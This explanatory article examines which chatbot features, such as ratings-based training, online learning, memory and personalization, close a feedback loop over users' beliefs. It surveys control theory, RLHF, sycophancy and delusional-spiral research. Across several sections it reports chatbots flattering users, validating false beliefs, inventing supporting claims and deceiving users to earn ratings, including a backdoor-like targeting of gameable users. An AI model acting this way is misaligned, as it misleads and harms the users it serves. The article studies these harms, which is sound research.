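# Which chatbot features close a feedback loop over what users believe

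## What a feedback loop over beliefs consists of

In a feedback loop, a system acts on something, measures the result, and adjusts its next action accordingly. Thermostats, cruise control and aircraft autopilots work this way. The mathematician Norbert Wiener introduced cybernetics, the general study of such systems, in 1948. *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of AI that controls machines, describes Wiener's subject as systems whose actions affect the conditions they later observe.

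A feedback loop can run through a person instead of a machine. A chatbot is a program that converses with people using a large language model, an artificial neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The loop passes through a user's beliefs when a chatbot's reply changes what the user believes, the change leaves some trace in the user's next message or rating, and the chatbot's later replies depend on that trace. This may lead to belief shaping, a lasting change in a user's beliefs caused by how the system selects its replies, whether or not anyone intended it.

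Several features of today's chatbots look like parts of such a loop, though they may not add up to a working one. Developers train chatbots on users' thumbs-up ratings and may keep updating them based on users' reactions after release. Many chatbots also keep notes on a user from one chat to the next, or adapt their replies to the person.

### Chollet's argument

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras and was then an engineer at Google, published an essay about social media, "What Worries Me About AI", on March 28, 2018. According to *Algorithms at your service, not you at theirs*, an article that summarized its conclusions two months later, Chollet started from two facts about the platforms: they know enough about people to build psychological models of them, and they increasingly control what people read. The data let a platform perceive a person's mental state, and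 control over what the person reads lets it act on that state. Chollet concluded that a sufficiently advanced algorithm that can do both "in a continuous loop" can hijack beliefs and behavior.

Chollet described the mechanism in a later interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *François Chollet*. The system observes a person's current state of mind, predicts how they would react to different content, and shows them whatever is most likely to move their mind in the chosen direction. It repeats this continuously, for whole populations. In one of Chollet's examples, a platform strengthens a user's political belief by showing their post to people who will like it, or weakens the belief by showing the post to opponents, whose attacks make the user think twice before repeating it.

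The danger can arise without anyone intending the outcome. Chollet observed that news feed algorithms had no explicit political goal. They maximized engagement, meaning clicks and other reactions, and false stories did well by that measure because their inventors could make them as outrageous as they liked. Chollet therefore proposed letting users set the algorithm's goal. Rating individual items would not be enough, because a Spotify listener who rates songs still has no say over what the algorithm optimizes.

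The argument describes what a system could do if it joined perception, action and a goal in a loop, and it leaves open which products have all three. It also assumes that the human mind has a great many exploitable weaknesses, which Chollet stated by analogy with software rather than demonstrated. A chatbot composes each reply for a single reader, who then answers in full sentences, whereas a news feed picks from items that other people have made and learns about its readers mostly from clicks.

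### The parts of a loop

Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, explains the same worry with a household thermostat. A thermometer reads the temperature of the house (the *observation*), and a heater warms the rooms (the *action*). When the reading crosses the target, the controller switches the heater on or off, so that the next action differs from the last (the *update*). The homeowner's chosen temperature is the *objective*.

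Rosenberg then replaces the house with a person, whom an AI system influences by detecting their reaction, adjusting its tactics and repeating. The objective might come from a sponsor who wants to sell a car. Rosenberg has augmented-reality glasses in mind, with cameras and eye trackers serving as the thermometer. An ordinary chatbot has less information, mainly the user's words and clicks, but the same four parts apply: what the system detects about the user, what it says, what changes as a result, and what the change is meant to increase.

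*Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) puts the cycle into symbols. Let xₜ stand for whatever the system carries forward at step t, such as a draft, an answer or a policy. A rule G turns xₜ into an output. A rule H combines that output with outside information ωₜ, which may come from a user, and yields a feedback signal eₜ. A rule Φ then produces the next state:

xₜ₊₁ = Φ(xₜ, eₜ), where eₜ = H(G(xₜ), ωₜ)

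G corresponds to action, H to observation and Φ to update. The objective is separate from these three and is visible only in the direction of Φ's updates. The signal eₜ can be a reward, a critique or a preference, and need not measure the distance from a target as a thermostat's signal does. A click on a thumbs-up button can therefore drive a loop even though no one has set a target number of clicks.

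The comparison with a house is imperfect because people may change how they respond as a system steers them. *Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI* (2022) notes that in classical control, the mathematical description of the controlled system does not change in response to the control signals. A house loses heat at the same rate however often the heater has run, but people who have been through a long conversation may respond differently to the next one.

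### What "open" and "closed" mean

FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the online companion to a control textbook, defines a loop as closed when its parts connect in a cycle and open when something breaks the cycle. A boiler on a timer runs in open loop. It burns for two hours every morning, however warm or cold the house is, because no thermometer reading reaches the switch.

Keeping a feedback loop open means preventing the observed effect of one action from changing the next. Newcomers tend to read the term the opposite way, because in everyday speech "open" suggests something live or accessible and "closed" something finished. The words are used here as they are for an electrical circuit, where current flows only when the circuit is closed.

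An open loop can still change minds. A printed pamphlet may persuade thousands of readers, but its text stays the same however they respond. A closed loop is not bad in itself. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that closed-loop systems can have desirable properties that open-loop systems lack. Users benefit from a closed loop when they tell a chatbot that it misread a question and then get a better answer.

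The phrases "positive feedback" and "negative feedback" cause confusion. In systems theory, a positive loop amplifies a disturbance and a negative loop, such as a thermostat, dampens it. But some writers on machine learning call a loop negative because its consequences are harmful, a usage that *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) criticizes. The terms "amplifying" and "dampening" avoid this confusion. A loop over beliefs could dampen, holding a user near some opinion, or amplify, pushing a mild suspicion a little further at each turn.

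Most real systems are partly open-loop and partly closed-loop. *Physical AI* treats the distinction as a spectrum and gives the example of a robot arm that follows a planned path without correction, inside a slower feedback loop that makes corrections afterward. Chatbots are layered in much the same way.

### Three timescales

Within a conversation, a chatbot's replies change because its input text changes. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Technological folie à deux* that at every turn the program sends the language model the entire conversation so far, along with background instructions that the user may not see. The model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, stay the same. The changes happen within seconds, and a new chat starts without the earlier text.

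A chatbot program can carry information between sessions by saving text about the user outside the model and adding it to the input of a later chat. The methods vary by product. The model's parameters again stay fixed, and the adjustment affects only one user, but it can last for months.

Between model versions, developers change the model's parameters. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT‑4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after the model's launch in May 2024, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Each update reaches every user, including those who never rated a reply. Any one person's reaction has little effect on the update, since ChatGPT alone had about 700 million weekly users in 2025. At this timescale, the loop runs through the population of users and through the employees who choose the training signals and decide whether to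 release the result.

A chatbot's feedback loop can be closed at one timescale and open at another. If a developer excludes user ratings from training and a user switches memory off, each reply still depends on the earlier messages in the chat, but nothing in the chat will alter the next chat or the next model.

### How ratings train a chatbot

After its first stage of training, a language model can continue text plausibly but is not necessarily helpful. Developers improve it in part through reinforcement learning, a method of learning by trial and reward. In OpenAI's description, the model writes several responses to a prompt, the training process scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

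Scoring answers is difficult because, although a program can check a sum, nobody can write a formula for a good answer to a question about a failing marriage. Developers usually get around this with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the method to economics, philosophy and optimal control, a branch of the engineering that deals with thermostats. Lambert explains that developers cannot specify human preferences exactly, so they collect data on preferences and use it as a "proxy signal".

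In the most common form of the method, people look at two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It assigns each reply a number r, and training adjusts the numbers until the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B comes close to

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two replies have equal scores, the reward model predicts that raters will choose each half the time. When one reply leads by a point, the model predicts that they will choose it about 73 percent of the time. With thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings instead of comparisons, the reward model can predict the chance of a thumbs-up. Either way, it can then score any number of replies that no one has read, and the chatbot is trained to raise those scores. This training rewards the chatbot for matching any pattern in the raters' choices,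 including patterns that the raters themselves would disown.

It matters who rates a chatbot's replies. Many raters are paid annotators, who follow written guidelines and judge conversations in which they have no stake. Others are ordinary users, who rate replies to their own questions about their own lives. Developers can combine both kinds of ratings with other signals. The signals OpenAI lists include whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behavior, and whether users like them. How developers weight these signals shapes the finished model.

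Sycophancy is the best-known way such training can go wrong. A sycophantic chatbot agrees with users or flatters them beyond what the facts support. It may praise a poor business plan or withdraw a correct answer when the user objects. OpenAI also counts validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions as sycophancy. Dohnány and colleagues attribute sycophancy to the psychology of raters, who rate validation highly because people favor information that fits what they already believe and reason toward conclusions that comfort them. They class this as proxy failure, in which a simple measure diverges from the complicated thing it stands in for, as when universities use citation counts to measure intellectual contribution. Feedback is *gameable* when a model can get better feedback by harmful means, such as deceiving users or validating false beliefs.

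Sycophancy is a property of the chatbot's action and does not by itself create a feedback loop. A model that flattered every user in the same words forever would be sycophantic but open-loop, because users' reactions would not change its output. Sycophancy becomes part of a feedback loop if users reward the flattery and the reward then produces more of it.

### Belief, approval and continued use

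What a user believes, whether they approve of a reply, and whether they keep coming back are separate questions, though discussions of chatbot influence often conflate them. Suppose a user who is fairly sure that a herbal supplement prevents migraines asks a chatbot about it, and the chatbot answers that the evidence is weak. The user may be irritated and click thumbs-down, yet stop buying the supplement. Had the chatbot agreed, the user might have clicked thumbs-up without believing anything new. Either way, the user may return the next day for help with a spreadsheet.

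Companies can directly record whether users approve of a product and how they use it. Before a release, OpenAI runs A/B tests, in which randomly chosen users get a different version of the product, and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies shown side by side, and usage patterns. None of these measures what users believe. The eye trackers Rosenberg imagines would not either, because a widening pupil reveals attention or feeling, and a company could only guess at opinion from it.

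A system that needs to know a user's beliefs must infer them. According to *Physical AI*, a practical control loop rarely has access to the full state of the thing it controls, so engineers add an estimator, which combines sensor readings with a model of how that thing behaves. For a chatbot, the readings are mostly the user's sentences, which can be quite informative because people often type out what they think. But people also joke, test the chatbot, and ask on behalf of friends, so their sentences don't always reflect their beliefs.

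Inference of this kind is necessary only if the system targets beliefs. A loop that optimizes for approval can change beliefs without estimating them. If the replies that win the most approval also happen to reinforce users' errors, training on approval will produce more such replies, and no one's data will show the effect on belief. This applies Chollet's point about engagement to chatbots. Proof of a closed loop over approval therefore doesn't establish an effect on belief, which must be measured separately.

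### The four features

Most chatbot replies have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* states that the company uses this feedback to teach its models, so clicks on one version can help shape the next.

In online learning, the developer shortens the wait by repeatedly updating a deployed system from its own recent interactions with users. The signals may include ratings and whether people replied, left or came back. Recommender systems, which select posts and videos, can learn this way and may change their users in the process. *Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI* quotes a passage of the proposed European AI Act that would require developers of high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release to address feedback loops in which biased outputs return as inputs.

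Persistent memory consists of notes or summaries about a user that the system stores after one chat and gives to the model in later ones. If a user mentions a divorce in March, the chatbot may take it into account in June.

Personalization means adapting replies to what the system knows or infers about a particular user. It often draws on memory, but either can exist without the other. A chatbot can store a user's nut allergy and mention it only when the conversation turns to recipes, and it can guess someone's politics from a single message without storing anything. With personalization across sessions, two people can ask the same question and get different answers because of what each said weeks before.

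## Four views on where the loop closes

Researchers disagree about which of these features, if any, closes a loop over what users believe. Some locate the loop in training on user reactions, others in the notes a chatbot keeps. Many developers want chatbots to learn from their users and think they can manage the side effects. Researchers who have measured how personalization affects people doubt that it adds much. Most of them were writing about other topics, such as product quality or political persuasion, but their arguments apply directly here.

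### Training on reactions rewards influence

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that training a model on a reward signal creates an incentive to influence the source of that signal "by any means possible". When the signal comes from a person, one way to raise the reward is to change the person. Nobody has to intend this, since training reinforces any flattering or misleading reply that happens to earn more thumbs-up.

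People are easy to influence in this way. Users favor agreement, and they rate a reply when they read it, before its consequences appear. They also cannot see everything a chatbot does. If it falsely reports that it has booked a flight, they will probably rate the reply as though the booking were real.

Paid annotators have some of the same weaknesses, but Williams and colleagues consider users' ratings easier to game. A model normally has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators on average. A user who rates a reply, however, has often just described their own situation at length. Training can therefore produce a model that gives encouragement or frank advice depending on which the user is likely to reward.

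The good sense of most users is therefore little protection. The highest-scoring model behaves well with sensible users and badly with the few who reward bad behavior, and experiments with simulated users produced such models. Williams and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular cue. An attacker usually plants a backdoor, but ordinary training creates this one, and the cue is something about the user. A chatbot's memory could also supply such cues. Williams and colleagues don't expect better training methods to help, because the fault lies in the feedback and a stronger method would exploit it more effectively.

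"Influence" covers two different things in this argument. Suppose a rating r depends on the reply yₜ and on the user's beliefs at that moment, uₜ, and that each reply nudges those beliefs, so that uₜ₊₁ depends on both uₜ and yₜ. Training that counts only the immediate rating, r(yₜ, uₜ), favors replies that suit what the user already believes. Training that counts the whole sum,

r(yₜ, uₜ) + r(yₜ₊₁, uₜ₊₁) + r(yₜ₊₂, uₜ₊₂) + …

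also favors replies that move the user toward beliefs that will bring better ratings later. Some researchers expect manipulation to be most serious when training looks this far ahead. Williams and colleagues described the methods of 2024 as maximizing only short-term outcomes, under which any change in beliefs would be a side effect.

### Stored notes are enough

Other researchers think a loop can close without any further training. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of how AI systems can learn after release, argues that a system can go on learning from experience while the model's parameters stay fixed. Its subject is agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks as well as answering questions, but the scheme also fits a chatbot with memory:

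Mₜ₊₁ = T(Mₜ, eₜ; πₜ)

Here Mₜ is the stored memory and eₜ is the latest experience, including what the user said, what the agent did and what resulted. The policy πₜ is the set of rules for what to write, merge, look up or delete, and T applies those rules to produce the new memory. This is again the general equation for a feedback loop, with memory as the state carried forward.

The survey calls this the inner loop. It adds an outer loop in which feedback also changes the policy, so that a system might learn which notes to keep. Many existing systems run only the inner loop after release, because their designers write the rules by hand or train them in advance and then freeze them.

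The survey describes personalization in personal assistants, tutors and companions as "a continuous feedback loop" in which each interaction updates the system's model of the user, and that model steers the next action. The survey presents this as an achievement. A tutoring program that records a student's misconception can use it to choose the next hint. The program openly runs a loop over the student's beliefs, and the student has signed up for it.

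A stored note completes the loop only if it survives in storage, the system retrieves it, the model uses it, and that use changes what the agent does. The survey proposes that the least reliable of these steps limits the whole process. The same steps can also bring back a false observation later as an established fact, and repeated retrieval and summarizing can entrench it. Deleting the original note may then have little effect, because summaries made from it remain.

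Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, apply this concern to sycophancy. They call it persistent sycophancy when an agent writes down a claim it accepted from the user and a later chat relies on the note without being able to see the original conversation. Persistent sycophancy begins when the agent writes the note and lasts as long as the note does, whereas ordinary sycophancy ends with the reply.

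Suppose the user who believes in the herbal supplement mentions it in passing, and the chatbot records that the supplement prevents the user's migraines. A month later the user asks what to pack for a trip, and the chatbot suggests the supplement. Mao and colleagues found that agents often recorded a claim with more authority than the user had given it, and sometimes omitted that it came from the user. The user may then mistake their own guess for independent advice. This can happen without anyone training the model on the user's reactions and without any score going up. Mao and colleagues conclude that developers must control what agents write to memory as well as what they say.

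### The case for learning from users

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) argue that chatbots should learn more from their users. Paid annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, so a model trained on their choices learns preferences that researchers defined. This approach assumes that annotators represent users, and Han and colleagues think the assumption fails once a product serves huge numbers of people with different goals and values.

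They call reactions such as a heart emoji practical proxies for satisfaction and do not claim that the reactions measure it. They choose among these reactions based on whether they are common enough, are clearly positive or negative, and correlate with longer-term signs of satisfaction, such as continued use of the product.

Han and colleagues also expect side effects. Users seldom reward a refusal, even a proper one, so a model trained only on their reactions would learn to refuse too little. Meta's method therefore combines three reward models. One predicts users' reactions, and the other two, trained on data from annotators, score helpfulness and safety. Developers set the weight of each, and a penalty limits how far the chatbot drifts from its starting version. If the chatbot begins to optimize for users' reactions to the detriment of everything else, as it did in a live test at the highest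 weight on reactions, developers can lower that weight. Han and colleagues consider this effective in practice, but they say a complete solution remains an open problem.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, want models to learn from what users write as well as what they click. Users reveal what they want when they rephrase a question, object to an answer or add a detail they had left out. Jin and colleagues used a language model to classify the user messages in a collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27 percent were renewed attempts that contained feedback, and only about 1 percent were praise. On this evidence, written corrections are far more common than written praise, and they indicate what was wrong, which a thumbs-down does not. Learning from corrections therefore need not train a model to optimize for praise.

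Users also differ in the answers they want. In a sample of 5,000 people from the same collection, about 60 percent seemed to prefer expert-level answers and 24 percent answers that a beginner could follow. A model trained on pooled judgments will tend to serve the larger group. Jin and colleagues instead have a model summarize each user's preferences from past conversations in a short "persona", and they train the chatbot to produce replies that suit that persona. They trained on a fixed set of old conversations, but they hope for online learning and regard the resulting feedback loop as a benefit. They acknowledge that real conversations contain harmful and inconsistent feedback, and they use a reward model to filter it out before training.

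Advocates of this approach also have a possible answer to the charge that ratings reward deception. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a study of models optimized for simulated audiences, suggests that real users might reduce the harm by using outside knowledge to spot and penalize fabrications. This idea is left to future experiments, and it helps only where users know enough to catch the error.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports learning from users but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts a user's preferences in a commercially or politically valuable direction while appearing to serve them. The user's later reactions would then look like evidence of what they had wanted all along. That is a problem for the case for such learning, which depends on users' reactions revealing preferences that the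 chatbot did not create.

### The features may add little

Much of the worry about memory and personalization rests on the assumption that a chatbot gains influence as it learns more about a person. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should test this assumption against a proper baseline, because someone who talks to a chatbot every day may come to feel closer to it and find it more useful whether or not it remembers them. In a five-day trial, they traced several such changes mainly to repeated use. Personalization also made some difference to how people took advice and shared information, depending on how the developers had built it. The researchers argue that policies and safeguards should follow measured effects.

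Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, reach a similar conclusion about politics, where many people fear microtargeting, the tailoring of arguments to each voter. In their experiments, training and prompting a model to persuade mattered much more than giving it information about the person. They attribute much of the persuasion to the model's ability to quickly produce many relevant factual claims, some of them false. The same claims may work on many readers, which would explain why knowing who is reading helps so little. A chatbot could then change minds in open loop, as a pamphlet does, and closing the loop through personalization would add only slightly to the effect.

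This argument is strongest against memory and personalization. It is weaker against ratings, because the general behavior that Hackenburg and colleagues find so influential comes partly from training, which can include user ratings. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that they tested personalization based only on what people had stated about themselves, not on what a model might infer. They also caution that sycophancy and personalization could compound each other.

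### Where the views part

Williams and colleagues' argument depends on an objective, since training would not favor influence without a rating to raise. Mao and colleagues' argument requires only a model that tends to agree and a place to store what it agreed to. Both mechanisms are possible, because a loop can amplify without any objective. When a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, for example, the sound grows with each pass until it becomes a howl, even without a target volume. But a tendency to agree mostly amplifies whatever the user brought to the conversation, while training toward an objective can push beliefs in any direction that raises the rating.

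They also disagree about how much approval shows about belief. If people reward replies that confirm what they think, as Williams and colleagues argue, their ratings carry their beliefs into training. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones and was probably useful only for tone or style. That suggests users give hearts mostly for warmth, though agreeing with someone may be one way to seem warm. The written corrections that Jin and colleagues value show more about what a user believes, which can help or harm training. If a user "corrects" a true statement about vaccines to a false one, the false statement becomes a training example unless the filter catches it.

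Chollet imagined an algorithm that watches one person and adjusts to that person. Memory fits this description, as do personas that the chatbot updates between chats. Ratings fit it poorly, because developers pool them across users. If the loop must start and end with the same person, ratings do not close it. Williams and colleagues would reply that a model trained on pooled ratings can still treat users individually once it has learned to tell one sort of user from another.

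The evidence is thinnest on whether any of this changes what people believe. Williams and colleagues simulated their users, Mao and colleagues judged agents' answers, and Han and colleagues counted reactions, so none of them shows a change in a real user's beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people for their opinions before and after a conversation and found shifts that partly lasted a month. They also made some chatbots more persuasive by selecting replies with a reward model that predicted belief change. Belief change was that system's objective, but the researchers had to build it deliberately, using survey answers that thumbs-up buttons do not provide.

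## Does an ordinary conversation already form a loop?

Even without the four features, each of a chatbot's replies can depend on how the user reacted to the last one. This can happen within one long chat, even if the chatbot stores nothing for later, the user clicks no ratings, and the developer never trains on the transcript.

Some people have ended long chatbot conversations convinced that they had made a fundamental mathematical discovery or were trapped in a false universe. Researchers call this delusional spiraling. The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, had documented almost 300 such cases by early 2026. Many people blame sycophancy, and Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation by simulation in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. Their simulated user follows Bayes' rule, the formula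 for revising a probability in light of new evidence, so careless reasoning cannot explain any spiral that appears.

### One round, step by step

The simulated user is unsure about a single yes-or-no question. Suppose it is whether a herbal supplement prevents migraines, and suppose that in fact it does not. The user starts at even odds, and each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, picked at random in proportion to belief. A user who is 60 percent sure that the supplement works says so 60 percent of the time.
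2. The chatbot privately draws two relevant facts, such as a trial result and a patient's report. Each fact favors the truth with probability 3/5 and the false view with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. In a fraction π of rounds it does this sycophantically, making whichever claim best supports the opinion the user just stated, even if it has to invent one. In the other rounds it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it accurately.
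4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is always impartial.

A fact in the supplement's favor would turn up with probability 3/5 if the supplement worked and 2/5 if it did not. Hearing one multiplies the user's odds by (3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5, and hearing a contrary fact divides them by 1.5. Starting from even odds, a user who has heard n more supporting facts than contrary ones has odds of 1.5ⁿ to 1. One supporting fact raises the user's confidence from 50 to 60 percent, and five raise it to 88 percent.

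Chandra and colleagues call a conversation a catastrophic spiral if the user ever becomes 99 percent sure of the false view, or odds of 99 to 1. Eleven net messages give odds of about 86 to 1 and twelve give about 130 to 1, so the user passes that threshold on the twelfth.

The chatbot has no preferred answer and validates whatever the user has just said. If the user took the opposite view a round later, it would validate that too. Its observation is the user's stated opinion, and its action is the fact it selects to present. The user then updates their belief, which determines what the chatbot observes next.

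### What the feedback link contributes

The loop is visible in the chance that the next message supports the false view. For chatbots that follow the same rule in every round, that chance follows from the probabilities above:

| The chatbot's rule | User 50% sure of the false view | User 60% sure | User 88% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report a true fact at random | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Make a claim at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
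| Validate, inventing if necessary | 50% | 60% | 88% |
| Validate, using only true facts | 40% | 45% | 58% |

Under the first two rules, the chatbot runs open-loop because the user's opinion does not affect what comes next. Under the other two, each step toward the false view makes another step more likely.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of eleven values of π, the probability that a reply is sycophantic, from 0 to 1. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot, with a calculated chance below 1 percent. They were significantly more common when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and half of the simulated users spiraled when every reply was. A chatbot that always validates the user provides no information about the world, so the user ends up certain of whichever view they happened to favor early on.

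Invented facts might mislead people even without sycophancy, so the researchers added a control, a chatbot that made random claims at the same rate regardless of the user's opinion. This removed the feedback but kept the falsehoods. Some users still spiraled because they took noise for evidence, but fewer did so than with the sycophantic chatbot at every rate above zero. If every claim is random, the user's odds rise and fall like a gambler's winnings on coin flips, and about 23 percent of users will reach 99 percent certainty within 100 rounds. The feedback accounts for the rest of the 50 percent.

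### True facts and warned users

Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first barred the sycophantic chatbot from inventing facts, so it could only choose which of two true facts to report. When the user states the false view, the chatbot can support it unless both facts favor the truth, so it succeeds 1 − (3/5)² = 64 percent of the time. When the user states the true view, the chatbot reports a fact against it only if both facts go against it, which happens 16 percent of the time. Once the user is more than about 71 percent sure of the false view, most messages will support that view, even though they are all true. Spirals became less common under this rule, but they still increased with the rate of sycophancy.

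The second remedy was to warn users that the chatbot may be sycophantic, so that they estimate how often it is while also trying to answer the question. This lowered the rate of spirals much further. When the chatbot was very sycophantic, warned users usually worked out that it was useless as a source and stayed near even odds. Moderate sycophancy was harder to spot. Spirals remained significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10 and 50 percent of replies were sycophantic, and became less common as that share rose from 60 percent.

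Some risk remained even with both remedies in place. For warned users, a truthful sycophant was more dangerous than one that made things up, probably because selected truths are harder to detect statistically than fabrications. Real users have also continued despite their suspicions. Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that the universe around him was false, eventually suspected his chatbot of sycophancy but kept spiraling.

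### What the simulation leaves out

The user in this simulation has one question and can learn about it only from the chatbot, not from a doctor or a leaflet. Every message counts as new evidence, although real chatbots often repeat themselves and real users may notice. Chandra and colleagues chose the numbers for plausibility, and they report that a different starting belief or threshold changes how many users spiral but not how the chatbots compare.

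The realistic value of π is also uncertain. Chandra and colleagues take 50 to 70 percent as a rough estimate for leading models. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes the same measurements in more detail. Models were sycophantic in 58 percent of cases on medical and mathematical questions, but they abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in only about 15 percent. Much of this sycophancy may therefore do less damage than an invented fact.

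A second mathematical model gives the user some resistance. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, track a quantity H, the logarithm of the odds that the user gives the false view. It is zero at even odds and positive when the user favors the false view. For a user with no prior leaning, it changes at the rate

dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh(H)

The first term is the feedback. Its strength a is the product of how strongly the chatbot echoes the user and how much flattery sways the user. The second term pulls the user back toward doubt. This pull depends on r and is strongest on extreme beliefs because the function sinh grows steeply.

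When a is less than 2r, the user returns to even odds. When a is greater, any small shift away from even odds grows until the user settles into one of two stable beliefs, one true and one false. With r at 0.5 and a at twice its critical value, the user holds either belief with about 90 percent confidence. Mild sycophancy is therefore harmless to the modeled user, whereas in the simulation by Chandra and colleagues even a little raised the risk. Neither team fitted its equations to real users, so we don't know whether people have such a threshold.

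Ghosh and colleagues also model evidence from sources the chatbot looks up. Strong, authentic evidence can remove the false resting point and bring the user back. But if the chatbot picks sources to suit the user's belief, the evidence term grows in proportion to H and adds to the feedback. This agrees with the earlier result about selected truths. A skeptical friend would be more useful than a chatbot's citations, because the chatbot does not choose what the friend has read.

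### Evidence from real transcripts

Dohnány and colleagues proposed that users and chatbots reinforce each other's false beliefs. Alternatively, the user could drive the delusion while the chatbot echoes it. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, compared the two accounts using about 390,000 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A language model labeled whether each message endorsed a delusion. The researchers then estimated how much each endorsement raised the odds of another, and how quickly the effect faded, from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each speaker to their own later messages.

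The account in which users and the chatbot influenced each other fitted the transcripts far better than one in which the chatbot did not influence users. Users had a strong effect on the chatbot, but that effect lost half its strength in less than half a turn. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but lasted nearly twice as long.

The largest influence overall was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. On average, they roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion, whereas the chatbot's influence on the user multiplied the odds by about 1.5. Because the chatbot's input includes the conversation so far, its output feeds back to it in a loop that does not pass through the user. The simulated chatbot of Chandra and colleagues is not influenced by its own earlier messages in this way, so it would stop endorsing a delusion as soon as the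 user voiced a doubt, while a real one may continue.

These findings rest on the order of messages, and some third factor, such as a worsening illness, could affect what both speakers write. The labels also record what people wrote, which may differ from what they believed. An experiment would settle the cause, but Mehta and colleagues note that inducing delusions in people would be unethical. And because the 19 users donated their transcripts to research on chatbot harms, the results cannot show how often ordinary chats follow this pattern.

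*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) counted 4,761 conversations in the same transcripts, with a median length of 14 messages, or about seven exchanges. In the simulation, seven validating messages would take a user from 50 to 94 percent confidence, still short of the threshold. Some conversations ran far longer. After a message in which either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the chat was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Moore and colleagues could not tell whether such messages prolong chats or occur in chats that are already absorbing.

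Audits with simulated users show how a chatbot's behavior changes over a conversation. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, had a language model play a troubled or conspiracy-minded user for 20 turns, using ChatGPT's temporary chats so that nothing carried over between conversations. Weighted by severity, GPT‑4o showed three times as much harmful behavior per turn as its successor, GPT‑5. GPT‑5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic act per turn. The two models referred the user to outside help about equally often, but GPT‑4o did so mostly near the start and GPT‑5 increasingly toward the end. A fixed π cannot capture this kind of change, which matters because help is worth less if it fades as a delusion grows than if it increases.

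Feedback within a chat can also help the user. *AI Psychosis* (2026) found that delusion-related language increased over extended conversations, and that the increase shrank or reversed when the chatbot received a score of that language at every turn. A chatbot given this score has more information about the user than an ordinary one, and the loop becomes dampening because the chatbot uses that information to steer away from the delusion.

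### Evidence from experiments with people

Batista and Griffiths ran an experiment close to the simulation. They asked 557 people to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers, starting with the example 2‑4‑6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence, and a chatbot then gave them another example. The chatbot was an unmodified GPT‑5.1 for some participants, while others got examples from a list drawn up in advance, which their guesses could not affect.

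Among people with the unmodified chatbot, 5.9 percent found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5 points out of 100. Among those given the prearranged list, 29.5 percent found it, and average confidence fell by 57 points. Someone who guesses "numbers increasing by two" and then sees 8‑10‑12 has learned nothing but feels more certain. The prearranged examples often contradicted such guesses. Every example on the list was true, so the list corresponds to the impartial chatbot in the simulation. The experiment shows that opening the loop can help real people, but the puzzle was abstract and nobody had a stake in the answer.

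People with settled opinions are harder to move. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, had participants debate controversial topics for at least ten minutes with a chatbot assigned to the opposite side. On a five-point scale, participants' opinions moved little more than those of people who had only read a statement, while the chatbot moved more than a full point toward the participants' side. The chatbot evidently tended to give way, as a spiral requires, but it had started out disagreeing with the participants, and they mostly kept their opinions. Changes of stance also became rarer on both sides as the debates went on, rather than escalating.

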